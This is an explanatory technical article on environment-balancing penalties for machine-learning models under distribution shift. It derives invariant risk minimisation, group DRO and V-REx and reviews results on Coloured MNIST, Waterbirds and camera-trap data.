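# Environment-balancing penalties under domain shift and class-level shift

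## Training environments and the two kinds of shift

Environment-balancing methods train machine-learning models to keep working when conditions change. Developers divide the training data by the conditions under which it was collected, such as the hospital, country or camera. They then train one model on all the parts, adding a term to the training loss that grows when the model behaves differently from one part to another. They hope that a model that behaves alike across these conditions will also do so under new ones. Interest in the problem grew after work on causal inference by Jonas Peters and colleagues in 2016, and the best-known penalties for neural networks date from 2019 onwards.

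### A cow on a beach

The standard illustration is the thought experiment that introduces the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A developer trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most people photograph cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so the network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

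The same failure occurs with real photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave pictures of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its five most confident labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

In the same paper, Beery and colleagues measured the effect using 57,868 images from camera traps, which are motion-triggered wildlife cameras, at 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten of the places, then tested it on images from other days at those ten and from nine new places. Its error on 15 kinds of animal was 19% at the familiar places and 41% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so a change in which animals turned up probably does not explain the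 gap. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error at new places rose from about 2.2 to 2.5 times the error at familiar ones. Places also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, and cropping does not remove those differences.

Newer and larger models still rely on backgrounds. The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In its training set, 1,057 waterbirds appear over water and only 56 over land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found that a network with ordinary training classified 93.6% of the test pictures correctly but only 74.9% in its worst group, where a group is one combination of bird type and background. When they removed the rare combinations from training, the worst-group figure fell to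 33.4%. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model that they instructed to ignore the background, reached 70.6%. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured about 51% for two widely used image-text models, CLIP and SigLIP 2, without further training.

Backgrounds are only one kind of misleading cue. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 such cues and tested 15 large vision-language models on them. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer "rainy" even though the sky is visibly sunny. OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50% of questions about synthetic images containing a misleading cue. The collection includes only cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three strong models by 30 points or more, so the results show that large models have this weakness but provide little evidence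 of how often it matters in everyday use.

### Environments, risk and ordinary training

An *environment* is part of the data collected under one set of conditions, with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels. Many papers call it a domain. In the cow example, photographs from two countries could form two environments, with cows standing on grass in 90% of the pictures from one country and 80% from the other.

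The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

Here $X^e$ is an input drawn from the environment, $Y^e$ is its correct label, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from the label. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the data from all environments and minimises the average loss.

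Developers routinely pool and shuffle their data so that the training and test sets resemble each other. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this destroys the record of how the data change from one source to the next. In the cow data, only that record could reveal that grass is an unreliable cue. Grass is a good sign of a cow within either country, but the strength of that sign changes from 90% in one to 80% in the other, while a cow's shape is equally reliable in both.

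The shape is an *invariant feature*, meaning its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The grass is a *spurious feature*, meaning it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes across environments. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) notes that the inputs alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

A small numerical case from Martin Arjovsky's doctoral thesis makes the cost of ignoring environments concrete. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, generates data in three steps:

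$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow \beta_e Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and relates to it in the same way in every environment. $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and the coefficient $\beta_e$ that links them depends on the environment. Suppose $\beta_e$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Least-squares regression on equal amounts of data from both gives roughly $\hat{Y} = 0.18X_1 + 0.05X_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.18. The invariant predictor $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has an error of 1, more than five times as large, so it is the worse choice under ERM.

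In a new environment where $\beta_e$ is −200, the invariant predictor's error is still 1, but the pooled regression returns about eleven times the true value with the wrong sign. More data from the two training environments would not help, because the regression is already the best fit to them.

In the cow example, by contrast, if every cow has the shape of a cow and only 90% stand on grass, shape is the better predictor even within one environment. Arjovsky concedes that ERM would settle on shape given unlimited data. The problem arises because data is limited and networks have more parameters than training examples. So a model can depend on a spurious feature either because it is the best predictor in training or because it is easier to learn, and a remedy for one cause may not work for the other.

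In the long run, no method does better than ERM if the deployment environments come from the same source as the training environments, the developer cares about average performance, and nothing else is known about the data. The case for a penalty depends on knowing that some relations in the data are stable and others are not.

### The general penalised objective

Environment-balancing methods put that knowledge into the training loss. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023), in *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, use a general form equivalent to

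$$\min_\theta \left[\, L_1(\theta) + L_2(\theta) + \dots + L_m(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta) \,\right]$$

The loss $L_e(\theta)$ is the average loss of the network with weights $\theta$ on the data from environment $e$. The sum of these losses over the $m$ training environments is the ERM part of the objective, which favours accurate prediction. The term $R$ is the *environment-balancing penalty*, which grows when the network's behaviour differs across environments. It has no superscript, to distinguish it from the risk $R^e$. Methods differ mainly in which behaviour they compare. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for instance, checks whether one final classifier is the best possible in every environment.

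The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the average loss. When $\lambda = 0$, the objective is ERM. As $\lambda$ rises, training favours more even behaviour across environments at the expense of a higher average loss. In the numerical case above, the error would have to rise from 0.18 to 1. The objective still needs the loss term, because a model that gives the same answer for every input can be perfectly invariant and almost useless. Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult in practice because the training data alone cannot show how much accuracy is worth giving up for the sake of unseen environments.

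Such a penalty can only act on differences between the training environments. *Invariant risk minimisation* and its relatives need the spurious correlation to vary across environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states for text classifiers. If cows stood on grass in exactly 90% of the pictures from both countries, grass would appear to be an invariant feature.

The penalty also requires that a stable relation between features and label exists. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) consider diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in several hospitals. Imaging protocols vary between hospitals, and a penalty may teach the model to ignore that variation. But if doctors in different hospitals also use different criteria for pneumonia, the same lung can receive different labels, and in general no set of features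 will relate to the diagnosis in the same way everywhere. In such cases, Slavutsky and Blei therefore don't require invariance and instead model the hospitals' effects directly.

### Domain shift, label shift and class-level shift

Everything so far concerns *domain shift*, in which the set of classes stays fixed between training and use but the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, changes. Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is the class. With the classes "cow" and "camel", for instance, the pictures within each class look different in use than they did in training. The camera traps are a practical example, where the same species appear against new scenery.

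*Label shift* is a change in the proportions of a fixed set of classes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier that a hospital trains in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the classifier flags 5% of patients. An outbreak changes the proportion of people who are ill, $p(y)$, but an infected lung still looks the same on an X-ray, so $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed.

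Label shift has a well-understood remedy, which is to reweight the training examples. Each example of class $y$ receives the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the proportion of the class in training and $q(y)$ its proportion in use. If the true rate of pneumonia had gone from 0.1% to 5%, every pneumonia X-ray in the training set would count 50 times and every other X-ray about 0.95 times. The hospital has no confirmed diagnoses for January from which to compute $q(y)$, but Lipton and colleagues showed that it can manage without them. Under label shift the classifier makes the same kinds of mistake on each class as before, at the same rates. The hospital knows those rates from its August data and can count how often the classifier gives each answer in January, and solving a set of linear equations then yields the weights.

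The remedy rests on an assumption that is easy to overlook: the training data must contain every class that occurs in use. *Class-level shift* breaks it completely. Here the classes met in use are new, and they come from a different population than the training classes did. In face recognition each person is a class, and a system at the door of a building has to deal with people who were not in its training data. Slavutsky and Benjamini suppose that 80% of the people in the training data are blond, against 10% of the people who later use the system. They describe the change through an attribute $a$ of each class $c$, in this case hair colour:

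$$P(c) = \sum_a P(c \mid a)\,P(a), \qquad Q(c) = \sum_a P(c \mid a)\,Q(a)$$

$P$ describes the population from which the training classes are drawn, and $Q$ describes the population the network encounters in use. They differ only in how common the attribute is. The distribution of blond people is the same in both, and so is the distribution of photographs of any one person. A network trained mostly on blond people may learn features that distinguish them from one another but work poorly for everyone else.

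Open-set label shift is a related problem that also involves new classes. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) defines it as label shift in which a novel class may also appear when the model is used. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) illustrates it with a classifier trained only on dogs and cats. When given a picture of another animal, the classifier only needs to recognise it as unfamiliar and set it aside. A face recognition system cannot set unfamiliar people aside, because everyone it is used on is unfamiliar and it must tell them apart.

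Reweighting the training classes cannot do that. If a person is absent from the training data, $p(y)$ is zero, so the weight $q(y)/p(y)$ is undefined, and there are no photographs of that person to weight. Reweighting only changes how much each person already in the data counts.

One could reweight by the attribute instead. With the frequencies above, each blond person in the training data would count 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13 times, and each person with other hair 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 times. The weighted training set would then match the population met in use, even though every individual in that population is new. Reweighting requires knowing in advance that hair colour will shift, having recorded it for every person, and having a fair estimate of its future frequency. Slavutsky and Benjamini consider the case of a *hidden attribute*, one that nobody has recorded or even identified, which makes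 it impossible to reweight by the attribute or collect a dataset balanced on it.

A balancing penalty needs environments in which the frequency of the attribute varies, but it doesn't need a forecast of the new population. A developer cannot sort people into such environments by an attribute that no one has named, so the environments would have to be built from the training classes in some other way. The task would also have to change from naming people to verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Can penalties designed for recorded environments still help when the shifting variable is unknown and the environments must be built?

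## Invariant risk minimisation and the coloured-digit test

Statisticians compared environments to look for causes before machine-learning researchers did so to train neural networks. Invariant risk minimisation builds on *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), a method for finding the direct causes of a target variable. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed ICP in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, which a Royal Statistical Society journal published in 2016.

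### Testing every subset of variables

ICP relies on the fact that intervening on variables other than $Y$ may change the values of $Y$'s direct causes, but doesn't change the distribution of $Y$ given those values. This is often not true of a set of variables that leaves out a direct cause or includes an effect of $Y$.

For every subset of the candidate variables, the method predicts $Y$ by linear regression and checks whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments. It returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passes this check.

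Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when the experimenters had knocked out other genes than when they had not, so the empty subset fails the test. Peters and colleagues found no significant difference after allowing for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so that gene is a plausible cause.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, then at least 95% of the time every variable the method returns is a true cause. This is because the set of true causes passes its test at least that often, and when it does, no other variable can belong to every subset that passes. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which variables the interventions affected. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the method returns no causes.

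Arjovsky's thesis lists three drawbacks of ICP. First, a set of $d$ variables has $2^d$ subsets, so 20 variables require more than a million tests. Second, each test either accepts or rejects a subset, so if the data fit a causal model only approximately, ICP can reject every subset and leave the developer without a predictor. The third drawback, which matters most for images, is that ICP can only choose among variables that someone has already measured. No fixed set of pixels has a stable relation to the label "cow", because the cow can be anywhere in the picture, so a network has to compute stable features such as shape from the pixels.

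### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that learns the stable features itself. They split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The whole predictor is $w \circ \Phi$. By their definition, $\Phi$ *elicits an invariant predictor* if a single classifier is the best possible one on top of it in every environment:

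$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e$$

For the usual loss functions, this means that inputs with the same features have the same average label in every environment. In the cow example, a representation that encodes only grass generally fails this condition, while one that encodes the animal's shape can meet it.

The first example in the paper applies the definition to three variables:

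$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

As in the numerical case from Arjovsky's thesis, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The strength of the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ changed between environments in the thesis case but is constant here. Instead, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

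A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on $X_2$ alone gives 20/21 in the first and 40/41 in the second. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of 10/11 in the first and 20/21 in the second. Of these three regressions, only the one on $X_1$ is invariant.

ICP would reject the true cause, $X_1$, because the errors around it have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The definition of invariance used by Arjovsky and colleagues allows the amount of noise to vary between environments, because it compares only the best predictions.

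Since a predictor that ignores its input can also be invariant, IRM looks for the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e$$

This problem has two levels. The outer level searches for a representation and a classifier, but checking each candidate requires solving an inner problem, which is to find the best classifier in each environment. Solving the inner problem again whenever a neural network's representation changes is impractical.

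### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues reached a practical version, IRMv1, through a series of simplifications. They began by replacing the strict constraint with a penalty $D$, which measures how far $w$ is from being optimal in environment $e$:

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e) \right]$$

An obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that environment. In linear regression a formula gives the best classifier directly:

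$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right]$$

But this distance can grow as the representation approaches the invariant one. Suppose the representation passes on $X_1$ unchanged and multiplies $X_2$ by $c$, and the classifier uses only $X_1$. The representation is invariant when $c = 0$. If $c$ is tiny but not zero, the best classifier can still recover $X_2$ by giving it a very large weight. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the squared distance is about 1.7 at $c = 1$ and about 8,265 at $c = 0.01$, but drops to zero at $c = 0$. Gradient-based training would therefore push the representation away from the solution.

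The trouble comes from inverting a matrix, and multiplying through by that matrix removes it:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right] \right\|^2$$

This quantity is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the same environment, it equals $100c^2$, so it falls smoothly from 100 at $c = 1$ to 0.01 at $c = 0.01$ and reaches zero at the invariant representation.

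Rescaling can still shrink the new penalty without making the predictor any more invariant. Halving every feature and doubling every classifier weight leaves all predictions unchanged but divides the penalty by four, and repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes. Arjovsky and colleagues prevented this by fixing the classifier and training only the representation. Fixing the classifier does not, in principle, restrict the predictor, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. They also proved that for linear predictors the fixed classifier can simply multiply by 1, so that the representation's output is the prediction.

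The last simplification extends the penalty beyond linear regression. Apart from a constant factor, $D_{\text{lin}}$ is the squared gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, and a gradient exists for other losses too. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying all predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the loss in an environment. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the penalty as measuring how much a small rescaling would improve the representation. For a classifier, a larger scale means more confident predictions. The penalty is therefore positive if the model is too confident in one country and too cautious in another, even if the two errors cancel out in the pooled data.

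Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the gradient from small random batches of data. Squaring one noisy estimate would make the penalty too large on average, so they multiply estimates from two separate batches. The penalty takes little computation, but it is not convex, so the result of training can depend on the network's starting weights.

### Gradients that cancel when pooled

The three-variable example shows how the penalty changes the solution. Consider predictors of the form

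$$f = (1-b)X_1 + bX_2$$

where $b$ is the weight on the spurious feature. The best regression in each environment has this form, and so does the best regression on the pooled data. Write $N$ for the noise in $Y$ and $M$ for the noise in $X_2$. The prediction is then $X_1 + bN + bM$, and the error $Y - f$ is $(1-b)N - bM$. Since $N$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and $M$ has variance 1, the risk is

$$R^e = (1-b)^2\sigma^2 + b^2$$

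Multiplying the prediction by $w$ and differentiating the squared error at $w = 1$ gives

$$\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w f) = 2\left(b^2 - b(1-b)\sigma^2\right)$$

With equal amounts of data from both environments, ERM minimises the average risk, $15(1-b)^2 + b^2$. The minimum is at $b = 15/16$, so ERM relies almost entirely on $X_2$. The table compares this solution with the invariant one.

| | ERM, $b = 15/16$ | Invariant predictor, $b = 0$ |
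|---|---|---|
| Risk where $\sigma^2 = 10$ | 0.92 | 10 |
| Risk where $\sigma^2 = 20$ | 0.96 | 20 |
| Gradient where $\sigma^2 = 10$ | +0.59 | 0 |
| Gradient where $\sigma^2 = 20$ | −0.59 | 0 |

At the ERM solution, smaller predictions would reduce the loss in the first environment and larger ones would reduce it in the second. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, so ERM stops there. IRMv1 squares the gradients before adding them, which prevents them from cancelling, and the sum is about 0.69.

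The gradient is zero at each environment's separate best fit, $b = 10/11$ in the first and $b = 20/21$ in the second. Only $b = 0$ makes both gradients zero. If the weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ can vary independently, one other predictor, which always outputs 0, has zero gradients in both environments. Its risks are 20 and 40, so the loss term favours $X_1$.

The invariant predictor's average risk on the training data is 15, 16 times that of ERM. As in the case from the thesis, it does better than ERM only if the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ changes enough after deployment.

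Minimising the loss in the worst training environment would not help here. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that doing so amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' risks. In the example, every such average gives a $b$ between 10/11 and 20/21.

The penalty has to be very strong to remove the spurious feature. With free weights on both variables and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the minimum of the IRMv1 objective still gives $X_2$ a weight of about 0.23. Raising $\lambda$ to a million reduces the weight to about 0.03.

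Arjovsky and colleagues also tested a larger version of the example, with ten causes and ten effects of the target. They generated 1,000 samples from each of three environments, and in some versions added hidden variables or mixed the inputs so that no single input was a cause. IRMv1 estimated the weights on causes and effects more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight versions, and in most its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP tended to reject most variables, so it gave little weight to effects but also missed many causes.

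### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses images. MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into *Coloured MNIST*, a task with two classes and a misleading colour, in four steps:

1. Give each picture a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25% to obtain the final label.
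3. Copy the final label to a colour code, flipping it with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The digit's shape predicts the final label with 75% accuracy in all three environments. Colour predicts it with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment, where the relation is reversed.

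The label noise in the second step makes the test hard because it makes colour a better predictor than the digit's shape in both training environments. Without the noise, a perfect digit recogniser would always be right and could not improve its accuracy by using colour. The test therefore concerns spurious features that are more accurate in training, rather than those that are only easier to learn.

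Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks ten times with each method. For reference, they also trained networks with ERM on greyscale pictures, so that the networks could not use colour.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
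| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM does far worse than guessing on the test because it relies on colour. Its training accuracy exceeds the 85% that colour alone gives on average. Using shape as well cannot explain the excess, because colour is the better predictor whenever the two disagree, so the network must have memorised some of the noisy labels.

IRMv1's training accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy is about 50 points higher. Colour still has some influence on IRMv1, because its accuracy drops four points from training to testing. A predictor that used only shape would do equally well on both, as the greyscale networks nearly do. Arjovsky and colleagues also compared how often the label was 1 among pictures with the same network output. These frequencies were more alike across environments for IRMv1 than for ERM, but they still differed at extreme outputs, where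 there were few examples.

The result was less stable when others repeated the experiment. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) measured a test accuracy of 62.8% for IRMv1 over ten runs, against 10.5% for ERM and 71.4% for the greyscale networks. The standard deviation for IRMv1 was 9.6 points, compared with 2.5 in the original paper. The programmer who wrote *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the code, asked readers for settings that would make training stable, and also noticed that the original code starts with a low penalty weight and then jumps to a high one.

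Ahuja and colleagues replaced the two-level problem with a game. Each environment has its own classifier, and the average of all the classifiers makes the prediction. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each time reducing the average classifier's loss in one environment. Ahuja and colleagues proved that, for broad families of classifiers, the equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant predictors. On Coloured MNIST, a version with a fixed representation reached 59.9% with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the game made the results steadier but not more accurate.

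A separate doubt concerns how the settings were chosen. Using the hyperparameters of the original IRM experiment, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) reports 68.7% on the same task for V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between environments. According to the caption to its results, some of them depended on tuning on the test set. Such tuning uses information about the reversed colours, which a developer facing an unknown environment would not have. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can remove a known spurious feature, but not that a developer could find the right settings without knowing how the feature will change.

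### Changing the gap between environments

Choe and colleagues varied Coloured MNIST to see when the penalty works. They first changed the difference in colour-flip probability between the two training environments while keeping the average at 20%. IRMv1's test accuracy was above 50% once the probabilities differed by five percentage points. It kept rising as the difference grew and came close to the 70.6% that their greyscale network reached.

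A second experiment made shape unreliable too, by flipping labels more often in one training environment than in the other. This is more realistic, since no feature is perfectly stable in real data. With a five-point gap between the flip rates, test accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 66.2% with no gap. At ten points, shape varied as much between environments as colour did, and accuracy was close to 50%. As the gap widened further, accuracy continued to fall towards the level of ERM. IRMv1 thus favoured whichever feature varied less, even when that feature was colour. ICP, by contrast, can reject every subset of predictors when no relation is exactly stable.

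The method also worked on a text version of the task. Choe and colleagues took sentences labelled as positive or negative, flipped a quarter of the labels, and ended most positive sentences with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark. They reversed the punctuation in the test data. A simple word-based model reached 30.4% accuracy with ERM and 61.4% with IRMv1, almost the same as the 61.5% it reached when trained without the misleading punctuation. As with the colours, the experimenters had planted a single spurious feature and knew that its strength differed between environments.

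### How many environments the theory requires

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in a linear setting, invariance across a few training environments extends to new ones. Their theorem assumes that the label is a linear function of some hidden, stable features plus noise that is independent of those features. The developer observes only a linear mixture of the stable features and spurious ones. The spurious features may depend on the stable features and the noise in any way, but a linear function must be able to recover the stable features from the mixture.

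Under these assumptions, if the training environments are numerous and varied enough, any linear representation that elicits an invariant predictor across them also does so across all other environments of this kind. The required number is more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. A representation that keeps more features needs fewer environments.

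The proof counts independent directions. Suppose a predictor is not the stable one but appears optimal in every training environment. Each environment then yields a vector that the representation must map to zero. A representation of rank $r$ can map only $d - r$ independent directions to zero. If the environments are varied enough, their vectors span more than $d - r$ independent directions, so the predictor must be suboptimal in at least one environment.

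The variety among environments has to come from real differences in the data. Splitting a dataset at random adds none, because the parts have the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can produce different environments, but it can also destroy the stable relation that the method is supposed to find.

The theorem often requires far more environments than the experiments suggest are needed. For the three-variable example, with two inputs and one feature to keep, it requires more than three, although two are enough. For the larger version, with 20 inputs and ten causes, it requires more than 12, but the experiment used three. Arjovsky's thesis extends the argument to nonlinear predictors, but the required number still grows with the number of parameters. This extension also assumes that the environments are varied enough, in a sense that Arjovsky could not show to be typical.

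Coloured MNIST has more structure, and Arjovsky proved that for tasks like it, two environments are enough to ensure that every invariant representation discards the colour, except for special combinations of flip probabilities. The proof covers a two-valued label with a hidden cause, such as the shape of a digit, and a two-valued effect, such as its colour. The input must contain enough information to recover both the cause and the effect. In Coloured MNIST, a red picture of a 7 has label 1 with a probability of about 92% in the first training environment and 96% in the second. If the representation discards colour, the probability is 75% in both.

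This result requires the label probabilities to match for every value of the representation. IRMv1 applies a weaker condition, checking only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the loss, so a predictor can pass it while still using colour. Later researchers built cases in which IRM fails for this and other reasons. Large networks pose a further problem because they can fit their training data almost perfectly, leaving little loss for rescaling to reduce in any environment. Lin (2022) showed in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM then reduces to ERM.

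## Penalties on risk, calibration and gradients

IRMv1 penalizes a model when rescaling its predictions would reduce the loss in an environment. Other penalties compare risks, the calibration of predicted probabilities, or the gradients of individual examples across environments. A model can be similar across environments on one of these measures but not on another, so the methods can choose different predictors from the same data.

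### Minimising the worst group's loss

One common alternative to IRM does no balancing at all. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.3 and 0.5. If the first loss falls to 0.1, the gap between the groups doubles, but the objective stays at 0.5. A balancing penalty would increase because the gap is wider.

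Minimising the worst group's loss also protects against every mixture of the groups, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. The range of shifts covered depends on how the groups are defined. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) formed one group for each combination of label and misleading attribute. This gives four groups in Waterbirds, a dataset they constructed, and changing the groups' proportions can reverse the link between bird and background. But this approach requires knowing the misleading attribute and recording it for every training example. If the groups were instead two environments with 95% and 90% of waterbirds over water, mixtures would cover only frequencies from 90% to 95%.

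Sagawa and colleagues judged their models by *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Besides Waterbirds, they used two larger datasets. In CelebA, the task is to predict hair colour from photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

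At first, group DRO brought little or no improvement on two of the three datasets. Large networks fitted almost every training example in every group, which left no worst-group loss to reduce. The method worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit by stopping training early or strongly penalising large weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
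|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping made ERM much worse on the two image datasets, so comparing the last two columns exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. With each method at its better setting, group DRO beat ERM by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was up to three points lower than ERM's with early stopping.

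Even with a strong penalty on large weights, a Waterbirds model's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to testing in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant chosen by the developer. This makes training concentrate more on small groups.

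### V-REx: equal risks

V-REx does penalise unequal losses. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the environments' risks to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}\left(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\right)$$

The penalty can raise the risk in the easiest environment if that brings it closer to the risks in the others. This is accepted because differences between training environments may grow after deployment.

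Coloured MNIST shows how this works. Its environments differ only in how often the colour code disagrees with the label: 20% and 10% of the time in training and 90% in the test. As a result, the test distribution equals eight times the first training distribution minus seven times the second. Every fixed predictor therefore satisfies

$$R^{\text{test}} = 8R^1 - 7R^2 = R^1 + 7\,(R^1 - R^2)$$

A predictor that uses only colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in the training environments, and the formula gives an error rate of 90% in the test environment. A predictor with equal risks in training has the same risk in the test. Group DRO over the two environments considers only weights between zero and one, so it covers flip rates from 10% to 20%. Krueger and colleagues first extended group DRO by allowing negative weights, then found that the variance penalty was simpler and more stable. In other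 tasks, a new environment may not be a combination of the training environments.

They also proved that equal risks can identify causes. Suppose a linear predictor gives some variable the wrong weight, and an experimenter fixes that variable at a chosen value. The predictor's risk is then a quadratic function of that value, so at most two values can make it equal to the risk without the intervention. If the data include three different settings for each variable, only the true causal weights give equal risks across all environments. The proof assumes that the developer observes all the causes of $Y$, and that the interventions do not change how $Y$ depends on its causes or how noisy $Y$ is. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) still considered the theory behind V-REx inadequate, and in *Risk Variance Penalization* they proposed a slightly different penalty with a theoretical rule for setting its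 weight.

V-REx scored about two points higher than IRM on the original Coloured MNIST, but its advantage was clearest under *covariate shift*, where the frequency of different inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Krueger and colleagues made three new versions of the dataset, in which the training environments also differed in the frequency of the two classes, of certain digits or of certain shades. V-REx did better than IRM on all three. They then tried 340 random combinations of training settings for each degree of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, IRM never did better than guessing, while V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three versions, so settings that worked would be hard to find.

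There is no reason to expect IRM to help with covariate shift alone, because when each input has the same label probabilities in every environment, a representation that keeps the whole input is already invariant. However, a model with limited capacity may not be able to predict well on every input, and equalising the risks across environments can stop it from fitting common training inputs at the expense of rare ones.

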